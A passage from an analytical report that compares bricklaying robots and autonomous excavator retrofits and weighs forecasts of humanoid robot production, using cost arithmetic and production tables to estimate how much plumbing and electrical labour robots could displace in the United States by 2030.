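| Capital cost at 1,500 hours a year | $10 per m² | $10 per m² |

The near-exact match is a coincidence of the assumptions. If a Monumental team is twice as fast as assumed, its capital cost per square metre halves. Still, the table shows that a low purchase price doesn't by itself make a wall cheaper, since Hadrian costs 27 times as much but also builds 27 times as fast.

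Monumental's clearest advantage is that a team needs far less work to stay busy. Five or six houses with 90 square metres of brickwork each would fill a team's 500 hours, while a Hadrian needs more than 80 houses. The 50 teams can also work on 50 sites at once, and a breakdown stops only one team, whereas FBR loses half its capacity when one of its two Hadrians breaks down.

The cost of supervision could erase the small robots' advantage. One person paid $40 an hour to watch a single team adds $40 per square metre, half of the roughly $80 that Monumental would earn at £1 a brick. Hadrian's three-person crew adds about $6 per square metre because the machine is faster. If one person could watch four of Monumental's teams, the cost would fall to $10 per square metre. Software that made this possible would probably save the company more than cheaper robots would.

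Hadrian X glues large blocks into structural walls, which builders usually cover, whereas Monumental's robots lay ordinary bricks in mortar, often where people will see them. Builders may be willing to pay more per square metre for visible brickwork, and they can use Monumental's robots without changing their designs or materials.

Small machines are cheaper to try. Monumental could test its idea on one façade, improve the robots and then raise money for more, while FBR had to build a truck-sized robot before it could lay its first wall for a customer. A design mistake at Monumental affected machines worth thousands of dollars instead of millions. The lower financial risk also makes it easier to move into other trades. Al Khafaji estimates that only 10% of Monumental's technology is specific to bricklaying, and the company plans to teach its robots other jobs.

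Hadrian might still be the better machine for a developer that builds hundreds of similar block houses in one area. CRH was well placed to find such customers but didn't order the robot, which is evidence against this. But CRH was also deciding whether to rely on a small company that was losing money, so a stronger manufacturer might have won the order with the same robot.

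## Autonomous excavators: when the machine and its fuel already exist

Unlike FBR, companies that automate excavators start with a machine that factories already mass-produce and contractors already own. They retrofit it with sensors, a computer and controls. If hardware is a large part of what keeps robots out of the trades, digging should become autonomous sooner than plumbing, and so far it has. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports that a small number of excavators with empty cabs have done paid work on American building sites since mid-August 2026.

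Those machines use a kit from Bedrock Robotics, which former Waymo engineers founded in San Francisco in 2024. Bedrock's main rivals include Gravis Robotics, a Zurich company founded in 2022, and Built Robotics, an older American company.

### How a retrofit works

An operator uses joysticks and pedals to control the hydraulics, which turn the excavator's body, raise the boom, bend the arm and curl the bucket. In a retrofit, a computer sends these commands instead. Gravis mounts its kit on the cab roof, with cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. According to Equipment Journal, the system also uses satellite positioning and feedback from the hydraulics, which shows how hard the ground is resisting the bucket. Bedrock says its kit takes less than a day to install and makes no permanent changes to the machine.

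A person still decides what to dig. Equipment World's *Gravis Robotics Can Turn Any Earthmoving Machine into a Robot* describes how the user of Gravis's system marks an area on a touchscreen and presses play. The software then has to choose where to put the bucket, how deep to cut and how to move the body, boom and arm together. Every scoop changes the shape of the ground, so the software has to keep updating its map of the site.

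Bedrock trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of field work, according to *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026). Experienced operators at the contractor Sundt also taught autonomous machines how they dig. A Sundt manager told the construction magazine ENR that every operator works differently and that the system combines what several of them know.

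### The barriers that mostly disappear

Diesel removes the runtime limit because it stores about 60 times as much energy per kilogram as the battery pack assumed earlier for a humanoid. An excavator can work a full shift and refuel in minutes. The added electronics barely reduce runtime. If they used 1 kilowatt, that would be less than 1% of a 120-kilowatt engine's output.

Batteries are also less of a problem for an excavator than for a humanoid, because an excavator needs a heavy counterweight anyway. Gravis ran its system on a battery-powered machine at a trade fair in April 2025, according to iVT International. Cost is the bigger obstacle, as ENR (2023) reported that battery-powered heavy equipment could cost at least 50% more than diesel machines, not including chargers.

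Excavator makers have also done most of the durability testing. The Construction Index's *Accelerated testing for Liebherr excavators* (2026) describes a €2.5 million test rig in France that reproduces the stresses of digging at 17 times normal speed. A retrofit company benefits from such testing without paying for it, and only has to prove that its own sensors, cables and computer survive the mud and vibration. When the excavator itself breaks down, mechanics know how to repair it. In *Oil & Gas Fuel Your Growth*, Built Robotics promises parts and replacement machines within hours, because its kit fits ordinary excavators.

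Autonomous excavators need no new tooling to gain new skills. Gravis sells a system called Copilot that assists a human operator, and says contractors can later add autonomous trenching and truck loading through a software upgrade (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). By contrast, a redesigned robot hand could take more than a year to reach volume production.

The saving on capital is less certain. In August 2026 Bedrock was using only new excavators, which it had fitted with its kits and tested at its headquarters. Its technology chief, Kevin Peterson, expected it to be running on contractors' own machines by the end of the year. He said existing machines are harder to convert because Bedrock needs reliable signals about a machine's health as well as its surroundings. The kits also take time to develop. Built Robotics' *Made in America* reports that the company's own took seven years.

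### What a kit has to save

Few retrofit prices are public. In 2022 Built charged an hourly fee that covered its software, installation and support, and claimed savings of 20% or more, according to Robotics 24/7's *Built Robotics Collects $64M in Series C*. Flannery, Britain's largest equipment-hire company, and Gravis offer excavators with the kit already fitted, so a contractor can try one without buying anything.

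It is still possible to estimate what a kit is worth. Suppose an excavator costs $100 an hour to own, fuel and maintain, and its operator costs $43. If one remote supervisor paid $40 an hour watches five machines, supervision costs $8 per machine. The most a contractor could pay for the kit and software without losing money is then:

**Affordable hourly fee = ($143 × speed relative to a human operator) − $108**

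| Speed relative to a human operator | Affordable fee per hour |
|---|---|
| 80% | $6 |
| 100% | $35 |
| 130% | $78 |

The last row corresponds to Gravis's claim of productivity gains of up to 30%, reported in *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank* (Stanciuc, 2026). At human speed, the fee could be $70,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $35 an hour. At three quarters of human speed, the kit would be worth nothing because each job would tie up an expensive excavator for longer. Supervision matters just as much, since the affordable fee at human speed would fall from $35 to $3 an hour if every machine needed its own supervisor.

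Bedrock says its machines are approaching human productivity. Working longer hours would spread the excavator's purchase price over more work, but as of August the company had not yet expanded to digging at night.

### People near the machine and pipes under it

Failures can still do serious harm. Bedrock has installed its system on excavators weighing 20 to 80 tons, and a swinging bucket can kill someone or break a gas pipe in a second. Excavators are safer than two-legged robots in one way, because they normally stay upright when they stop.

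The usual way to protect people is an exclusion zone, an area around the machine that they must stay out of while it works. Bedrock says its excavators need no physical barriers. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the machine stops until the area is clear, then resumes without anyone restarting it, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026).

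The size of the zone depends on how quickly the machine can react:

**Radius of the zone = reach of the arm + (speed of the approaching person × time to detect them and stop)**

If an excavator's arm reaches 10 metres and the machine takes three seconds to detect someone and stop, the exclusion zone needs a radius of 14.5 metres for a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, or 22 metres for someone running at 4 metres per second. A large earthmoving site has room for this, but on a narrow street, people walking past would keep stopping the machine. Trucks also have to enter the zone, because the arm has to reach them to load them.

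The software can also keep the excavator inside a digital boundary called a geofence. Construction Dive reports that Bedrock's machines work autonomously only in approved conditions and stop if the system detects a fault. When a machine gets stuck, it alerts remote staff, but the Cruise accident showed that remote staff can't react in time to prevent sudden harm.

Buried cables and pipes are harder to protect because cameras and lidar can't see through soil. American contractors normally have to get underground lines located and marked before they dig, but the marks are approximate and old records can be incomplete. A site manager can bar autonomous digging in a strip around each known line and have people dig there carefully. An unrecorded pipe is still a danger because the hydraulics register it only after the bucket has touched it.

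Human operators hit pipes too, so the comparison with autonomous excavators depends on how many extra strikes the software causes. If an autonomous excavator saves $10 an hour and a broken pipe costs $50,000, one extra strike in 5,000 hours cancels the saving. Autonomous excavators are therefore better suited to open land with few buried lines than to city streets.

Bedrock has published too little to show how well its protections work. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* lists operating hours, incidents and near misses among the evidence contractors would need. It also notes that Bedrock is the only source for the claim that remote interventions are "rare".

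### What the machines have dug

| Date | Project | Reported work | Anyone in the cab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Bedrock and Sundt, factory site in Phoenix | More than 65,000 cubic yards | Supervised; cab not specified |
| 2025 | Gravis and Taylor Woodrow, Manchester Airport | Excavation, no volume given | Not specified |
| June 2026 | Gravis, Develon and KIBAG, Tuggen, Switzerland | First practical use of their joint excavator | Not specified |
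| From August 2026 | Bedrock at three sites in Nevada and Texas | Paid rough earthmoving, no volume given | No |

In Phoenix, the excavators loaded trucks driven by people and followed the same routine as a normal crew, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*. Peterson said Bedrock's share was about 10% of the customer's job. At an assumed 250 cubic yards an hour, one excavator would need 260 hours, or six and a half 40-hour weeks, to move 65,000 cubic yards.

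The Manchester project was Britain's first large-scale use of autonomous excavation on an active site, according to Construction Management. Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* describes the Swiss project. Gravis has also automated quarry material handling with the cement company Holcim. By March 2026, Gravis said its platform was moving "millions" of cubic feet of earth. A million cubic feet is only about 37,000 cubic yards, so two million would be slightly more than Bedrock moved in Phoenix.

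The August sites are the strongest evidence because nobody was in the cab and customers were paying. One of them, run by the contractor Zachry, is a 1.2-million-cubic-yard project, but Bedrock has not said how much of that the autonomous machines have dug.

Companies developing autonomous excavators have raised large sums, but the published record of their work is small. Gravis raised $200 million in August 2026 in a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Bedrock raised $600 million in October. The money will pay for more machines and for field teams to support them, but it is little evidence of how well the machines dig. Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, wants at least 100 machines in commercial operation by 2027, according to *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware* (O'Shei, 2026), so the number in late 2026 was probably below 100.

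### Have excavators moved faster than humanoids?

Autonomous excavators have taken on skilled work on building sites sooner than humanoids have. Bedrock went from its founding to paid work with an empty cab in a little over two years. Tesla has worked on its humanoid, Optimus, since 2021 without delivering one to another company. More humanoids have been built, but most of Tesla's were for testing and training. In 2026, Bedrock's excavators did the digging that operators are paid to do, while the humanoids on building sites carried cameras.

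Built's history complicates this comparison, because having the hardware was evidently not enough. Contractors already had excavators and diesel when Built developed its kit, and the engineering company Bechtel used Built's machines to dig trenches on Texas solar projects. Yet the kit did not spread through the industry, and Built now concentrates on a robot that installs piles for solar farms. Bedrock probably started faster largely because of better software and its founders' experience at Waymo.

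The work is also still limited. Bedrock's first machines did rough digging ahead of more detailed work, and in October one of its customers, Haydon, was still planning to test trenching. Autonomous excavators depend on the rest of the site, because a faster excavator sits idle if the trucks can't keep up. Construction Equipment's *Construction's Autonomous Future Starts with Operator Assist Functionality* (2026) argues that operator-assist systems are ahead of full autonomy, which fits Gravis's decision to sell both.

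Retirements may encourage contractors to adopt the machines, but Bedrock's figures overstate the pressure. The company says that 20% of construction workers are over 55 and that more than 40% of the workforce will retire within five years. Both can hardly be true unless many people retire before 60. The 40% also looks high beside The Rundown's figure that 23% of construction equipment operators were 55 or older in 2023.

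### Which trades have a machine to convert

Other heavy equipment is the natural next step. *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 one person supervised three autonomous rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico. According to Heavy Equipment Guide, Bedrock plans to automate dump trucks, bulldozers and loaders, and Gravis is exploring wheel loaders. Heavy equipment operators are therefore more exposed to retrofits than most tradespeople, especially on large, open sites.

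Bricklayers had no machine comparable to the excavator, so FBR and Monumental had to design their own. Plumbers and electricians don't have one either. Their drills, crimpers and screwdrivers are mass-produced, but a person has to carry each tool to the work, hold it in position and feel what it is doing. Adding a camera and a computer to a drill might help an electrician aim it, but the electrician would still have to carry it.

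An autonomous excavator can take over a small part of a plumber's job by digging the trench for a new water pipe. Someone then has to lay the pipe, join it and connect it to the house. A company that wants to automate most of what plumbers and electricians do has to build the robot's body as well as its software.

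## How fast robots could replace tradespeople: the production forecasts

Automating plumbing and electrical work would take many new robots, since the United States alone has about 1.3 million people in the two trades. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published its forecast of how quickly factories could increase production if robots became able to do most manual work and demand for them surged. Epoch AI does not predict when, or whether, robots will become that capable.

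### Estimating output from past surges

Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, factories would make about 75 million of them in 2031. Denain and Rivière put little weight on this figure, because fast growth is easy from a tiny base and most buyers so far have wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

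They also looked at what happened when demand for other complex goods suddenly jumped, mostly in wartime. The last column of the table shows the yearly growth after the jump divided by the yearly growth before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
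| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Drones are arguably the product in the table most similar to robots, so the low end may be a little too high.

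For their main scenario, they assume that growth in humanoid production slows to a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, and that output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. A surge in demand would then accelerate growth. Multiplying 2.5 by that acceleration gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years at that rate, output would reach between 9 and 34 million a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

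### Factories and gearboxes

We can't tell from wartime growth rates whether there would be enough factories and parts for so many robots. Even with unlimited money, building a new factory would take six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles.

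Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space from Agility's plant in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume the plant reaches 60% of that target. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The Oregon plant was making only 150 to 500 robots a year at the time, so the estimate relies on a level of output that Agility has yet to reach.

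Most parts would not hold production back. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints that trade a motor's speed for turning force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, of several types:

**Robots a year = reducers made a year ÷ reducers per robot**

Suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year. These gearboxes suit load-bearing joints such as thighs, and at six per robot, there are enough for 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers also make two million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows, and at four per robot, these are enough for the same number of humanoids. The true limit is lower because other machines need these gearboxes too, but 500,000 is still about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids.

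Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision. Suppliers' current plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Production of robots for the trades would probably run short of gearboxes sooner, because the robot in this calculation has simple hands. Denain and Rivière note that hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus could require three or more times as many gearboxes per robot. Fingers use a compact type called strain wave gears. Current supply, about 12 million a year, is enough for a million robots with 12 each, but only 333,000 with 36 each. Denain and Rivière don't expect this to slow production much, because the first big customers, such as warehouses, can manage with simple grippers, which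 are not enough for plumbing.

Considering both factories and parts, they conclude that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They are annual rates reached at the end of 2030, so fewer robots would be built during that year.

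The forecast leaves out two things that could speed up production. Robots could help build more robots, and AI far more capable than people could manage the expansion.

### Who bought humanoids in 2026

Estimates differ on how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026)). The research firm IDC counts nearly 25,000 (TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026)), and Smart Analytics Global counts 19,100 (TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*). A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026)). The counts may differ because the organizations define humanoids differently.

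Their forecasts differ even more. The table also includes Bank of America's, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*.

| Forecaster | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | over 50,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC | – | over 750,000 |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

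All three forecasts for 2030 are below the 1.5 million that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, as expected, since none assumes a sudden surge in demand. Forecasters have been raising their numbers, though. In April, IDC (2026) expected only 510,000 in 2030.

So far, production is on the path that Denain and Rivière assumed. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure. The third-quarter rate equals 64,000 a year. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027, slightly more than the scenario requires.

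The robots' current uses give less reason to expect them to replace tradespeople soon. Counterpoint finds that over 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% served or guided customers, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That leaves less than 3%, or fewer than about 660 robots, for all other uses, including construction.

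IDC's figures are similar. Research, education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Smart Analytics Global seems to disagree. It puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70%, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Perhaps it counts robots rented out to dance at shopping centres as commercial. In any case, few buyers were replacing skilled manual workers.

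### The case for a faster build-up

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that capable robots could become cheap and numerous within years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the way costs fall with experience. Each doubling of solar panel production cut costs by about 20%. If the same holds for robots:

**New cost = old cost × 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each doubling**

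A thousandfold increase in production is ten doublings, which would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks one could eventually cost around $2,000, and less than $1 an hour to run.

That hourly figure depends on robots working around the clock at human speed without supervision. Under the earlier assumptions of two shifts a day, a third of human speed and one supervisor for five robots, even a $10,000 robot would cost about $32 per human-equivalent hour, nearly all of it for the supervisor's pay.

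Todd estimates robot production from the car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without converting car factories, doubling annual output from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years if it doubled every year.

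Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. A reader with some knowledge of manufacturing replied to Todd that car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, that robot joints need far finer tolerances than car bodies, and that the expansion would take 20 years. Production figures for reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, support the objection. Building a billion humanoids a year with six planetary reducers each would take six billion reducers a year, 2,000 times the current output. Denain and Rivière consider a 30-fold increase by 2030 the top of the plausible range. Meeting Todd's five-year timeline would probably require a robot that needs hardly any precision gearboxes.

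*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if robots built more robots and factories, a possibility that Denain and Rivière set aside. It estimates that the number of robots could then double in about a year, and offers two rough calculations.

American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their buildings and machines. If they produced only more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and very capable AI managers might shorten that to one year or less.

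The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building factories in a hurry is expensive, which lengthens the payback time to between one and two years, but cheap AI engineering could shorten it to about a year. The calculation values every robot's work at today's wages, although wages for that work would fall as robots became plentiful.

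In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought expects the number of robots to grow faster as experience makes them cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of that number. It also expects that making millions of humanoids would take years even after someone had developed a perfect one, so its argument matters more for the 2030s than for the next few years.

### The case for a slower one

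Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks such forecasts confuse how fast research advances with how fast products spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, though copies cost nothing. Hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, each took more than 50 years.

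Driverless cars are the main example. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Yet Waymo's cars are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In September 2025, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that useful humanoids were a few years away, Scientific American reports.

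If CATL's cable-plugging humanoids save the company money, Brooks's prediction about profitable use has already failed. The history of driverless cars also suggests faster adoption if the count starts when the cars worked. Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold in the two years to April 2025.

Brooks admits he missed one case of fast growth. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid output would grow from 54,000 in 2026 to about 196,000 in 2030, an eighth of the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable.

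### Brains or bodies

These forecasts differ mostly in what they assume robots will be able to do. Todd, Forethought, and Denain and Rivière all assume a robot that can do the work, while Brooks doubts that anyone will have one before 2036. How soon one arrives depends on whether robots still lack the right software, which an update could supply, or the right body, which would require new hardware.

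In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate how fast robots could replace tradespeople. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, an update could make the tens of thousands of robots already sold useful, and it makes sense to extrapolate from current production.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks robots' bodies are not good enough either. Robot hands lack a person's sense of touch, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not pay for itself, however good its software. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Six years ago he saw Starship's delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company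 has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Cotra may well be right about warehouse work, since robots can now learn some tasks from a single demonstration, but Lee has the better case so far about the trades. Tesla has plenty of money and AI talent and is still struggling to make durable robot fingers. The Unitree G1, among the best-selling humanoids of 2026, is too short and overheats too quickly for any update to make it capable of a plumber's work.

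A fairly cheap test would be to have a skilled plumber repair pipes with a remote-controlled robot for several months. If the plumber could keep up a normal pace, the robot would lack only software, and Cotra's argument would apply to the trades too.

### From robots built to labour replaced

Output is only the first step towards displacement, a fall in demand for human workers because machines do their tasks. Robots wear out, most of them will go to other industries and other countries, and each may do more or less work than a person. A simple model connects these:

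**Next year's fleet = robots still working + new robots**

**Full-time workers' labour replaced = fleet × share sent to the trades × human-equivalent hours per robot ÷ 2,000**

The 2,000 is roughly the number of hours in a full-time working year. The next table applies the model to the United States at the end of 2030, under three assumptions: demand surges at the end of 2027, output grows smoothly from 200,000 robots a year, and each robot lasts three years. The fleet is therefore every robot built from 2028 to 2030.

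| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output reached by the end of 2030 | 1.5 million | 10 million |
| World fleet | 1.9 million | 7.5 million |
| Share working in American trades | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Human-equivalent hours per robot per year | 425 | 3,400 |
| Full-time workers' labour replaced | 800 | 319,000 |
| Compared with all electricians and plumbers | 0.06% | 24% |
| Compared with all construction jobs | 0.01% | 4% |

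The last two rows compare the result with the 1.3 million electricians and plumbers and with the roughly 8.3 million people, including office staff, who work for construction companies.

In the low case, 10% of the robots go to the United States and 2% of those work in the trades. In the high case, the shares are 25% and 10%. These shares are guesses, but data from 2026 give some idea of their size. Smart Analytics Global found that Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand in the first half of 2026. A Counterpoint forecast cited by Lichtenberg puts 84% of humanoids in warehouses, factories, shops and services in 2027, which leaves 16% for everything else.

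The hours come from the earlier cost examples. The low case uses the slow robot scheduled for 1,500 hours, and the high case uses the robot that works two shifts at full human speed.

The high case replaces about 400 times as much labour as the low one. Output accounts for a factor of four, the share of robots sent to American trades for a factor of 12.5, and the hours for a factor of eight. Displacement therefore depends at least as much on where robots go and how quickly they work as on how many the factories make.

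Supervision would reduce both results. If one person watches five robots, each robot needs 300 hours of supervision a year in the low case, which is most of the 425 hours it saves. In the high case, it needs 800 hours of supervision and saves 3,400.

The high case is very generous because it assumes robots work two shifts a day, which few homes or building sites would allow. But the share of robots it assigns to the trades could be too low. If robots could do an electrician's work, an American contractor would pay more for one than a Chinese warehouse would, so makers would send more of them to the trades.

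Displacement could also grow quickly after 2030. If output stayed at ten million robots a year, the fleet would reach 30 million by the end of 2033. With the other high assumptions unchanged, the robots in American trades would do the work of almost 1.3 million people, nearly as many as all the country's electricians and plumbers combined. Robots still couldn't do some tasks in each job, so they could not replace all of those workers, and many of the robots would go to other trades. In the low case, robots would do the work of only about 1,900 people by then.

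### What industrial robots did to jobs

The best-known estimates of robots' effect on employment come from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). Acemoglu and Restrepo compared how 722 local labour markets in the United States fared between 1990 and 2007. They counted an area as more exposed to robots if it had more jobs in industries that were adopting them quickly, such as car making. A struggling local economy might also affect how many robots firms bought, so they used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the part of adoption that came from better technology.

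"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The drop in employment equals about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

Critics point out that car making used far more robots than any other industry, so the results could partly reflect other problems in car-making areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo still found losses when they treated car making separately. A comparison between areas also can't directly measure the effect on the whole country, because cheaper goods from one area benefit buyers everywhere. The national figures therefore depend on a model of trade between areas.

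Studies of other countries found smaller effects or none. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, though low-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that German manufacturers cut jobs but service companies added about as many. Many factory workers kept their jobs, and the losses fell largely on young people whom manufacturers would otherwise have hired.

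None of these findings applies directly to the trades. One industrial robot can replace several people, while a humanoid replaces only 1.7 even in the high case above. The German finding about young workers seems the most likely to apply.

### Fewer apprentices first

Contractors can shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing workers who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected about 81,000 openings a year for electricians and 44,000 for plumbers between 2024 and 2034, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. Robots that did the work of 800 people would fill less than 1% of these 125,000 openings, and contractors with unfilled jobs would probably welcome them. In the high case, the robots added during 2030 alone would do the work of about 230,000 people. If they all went into these two trades, firms would need either much more work or fewer of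 their current staff.

Something similar may have happened in offices. *1m+ missing jobs*, published by Axios in November 2026, described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not from layoffs.

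AI is a possible cause, but the report does not establish that. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates gave them another reason to stop hiring. The pre-2020 trend may also be a poor guide to how many office workers they would need in 2026.

Apprentices would be the tradespeople most exposed to replacement. They often start by fetching, carrying and holding, which are the tasks closest to what robots can do. An electrical apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so a contractor who expects capable robots in 2032 might train fewer people from 2028. If the robots arrive late, there will be too few electricians.

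### Construction booms, office workers and earpieces

The current boom in data-centre construction is raising demand for electricians. Robots would add to this demand at first, because the factories that make them need wiring. If data centres and robot factories needed 100,000 extra electricians in 2030, they would offset almost a third of the labour replaced in the high case. When the boom ends, the displacement it had hidden could appear all at once.

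Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could affect tradespeople's pay before robots do. If one person became an electrician or plumber for every ten of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, the two trades would grow by about 11%, and wages would probably fall unless demand grew too. Licensing and long apprenticeships would slow this growth.

Lower wages would in turn delay the robots. If an electrician's cost fell by a fifth, from $43 an hour to about $34, even the $20,000 robot working two shifts would cost more, at $36 an hour.

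AI could also make less skilled people more useful without robots. Forethought describes manual workers who wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they work. It estimates that this could roughly double the average worker's output, and that better-run companies and former office workers could bring the total increase in physical output to about tenfold. The tenfold figure looks too high for repair work, since advice doesn't shorten the drive to the customer or the time it takes to cut a pipe. Lee, who is sceptical about humanoids, thinks AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

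A plumber's helper costs the employer about $29 an hour, including benefits and other charges. If AI guidance let the helper do a plumber's work at 80% of a plumber's pace, the work a plumber does in an hour would cost about $37 instead of $43. If a licensed plumber also had to spend one hour checking every ten hours of the helper's work, the cost would rise to about $42, eliminating most of the saving. Still, the helper can already work with their hands and climb stairs, so the contractor would need to buy only a camera, an earpiece and a software subscription.
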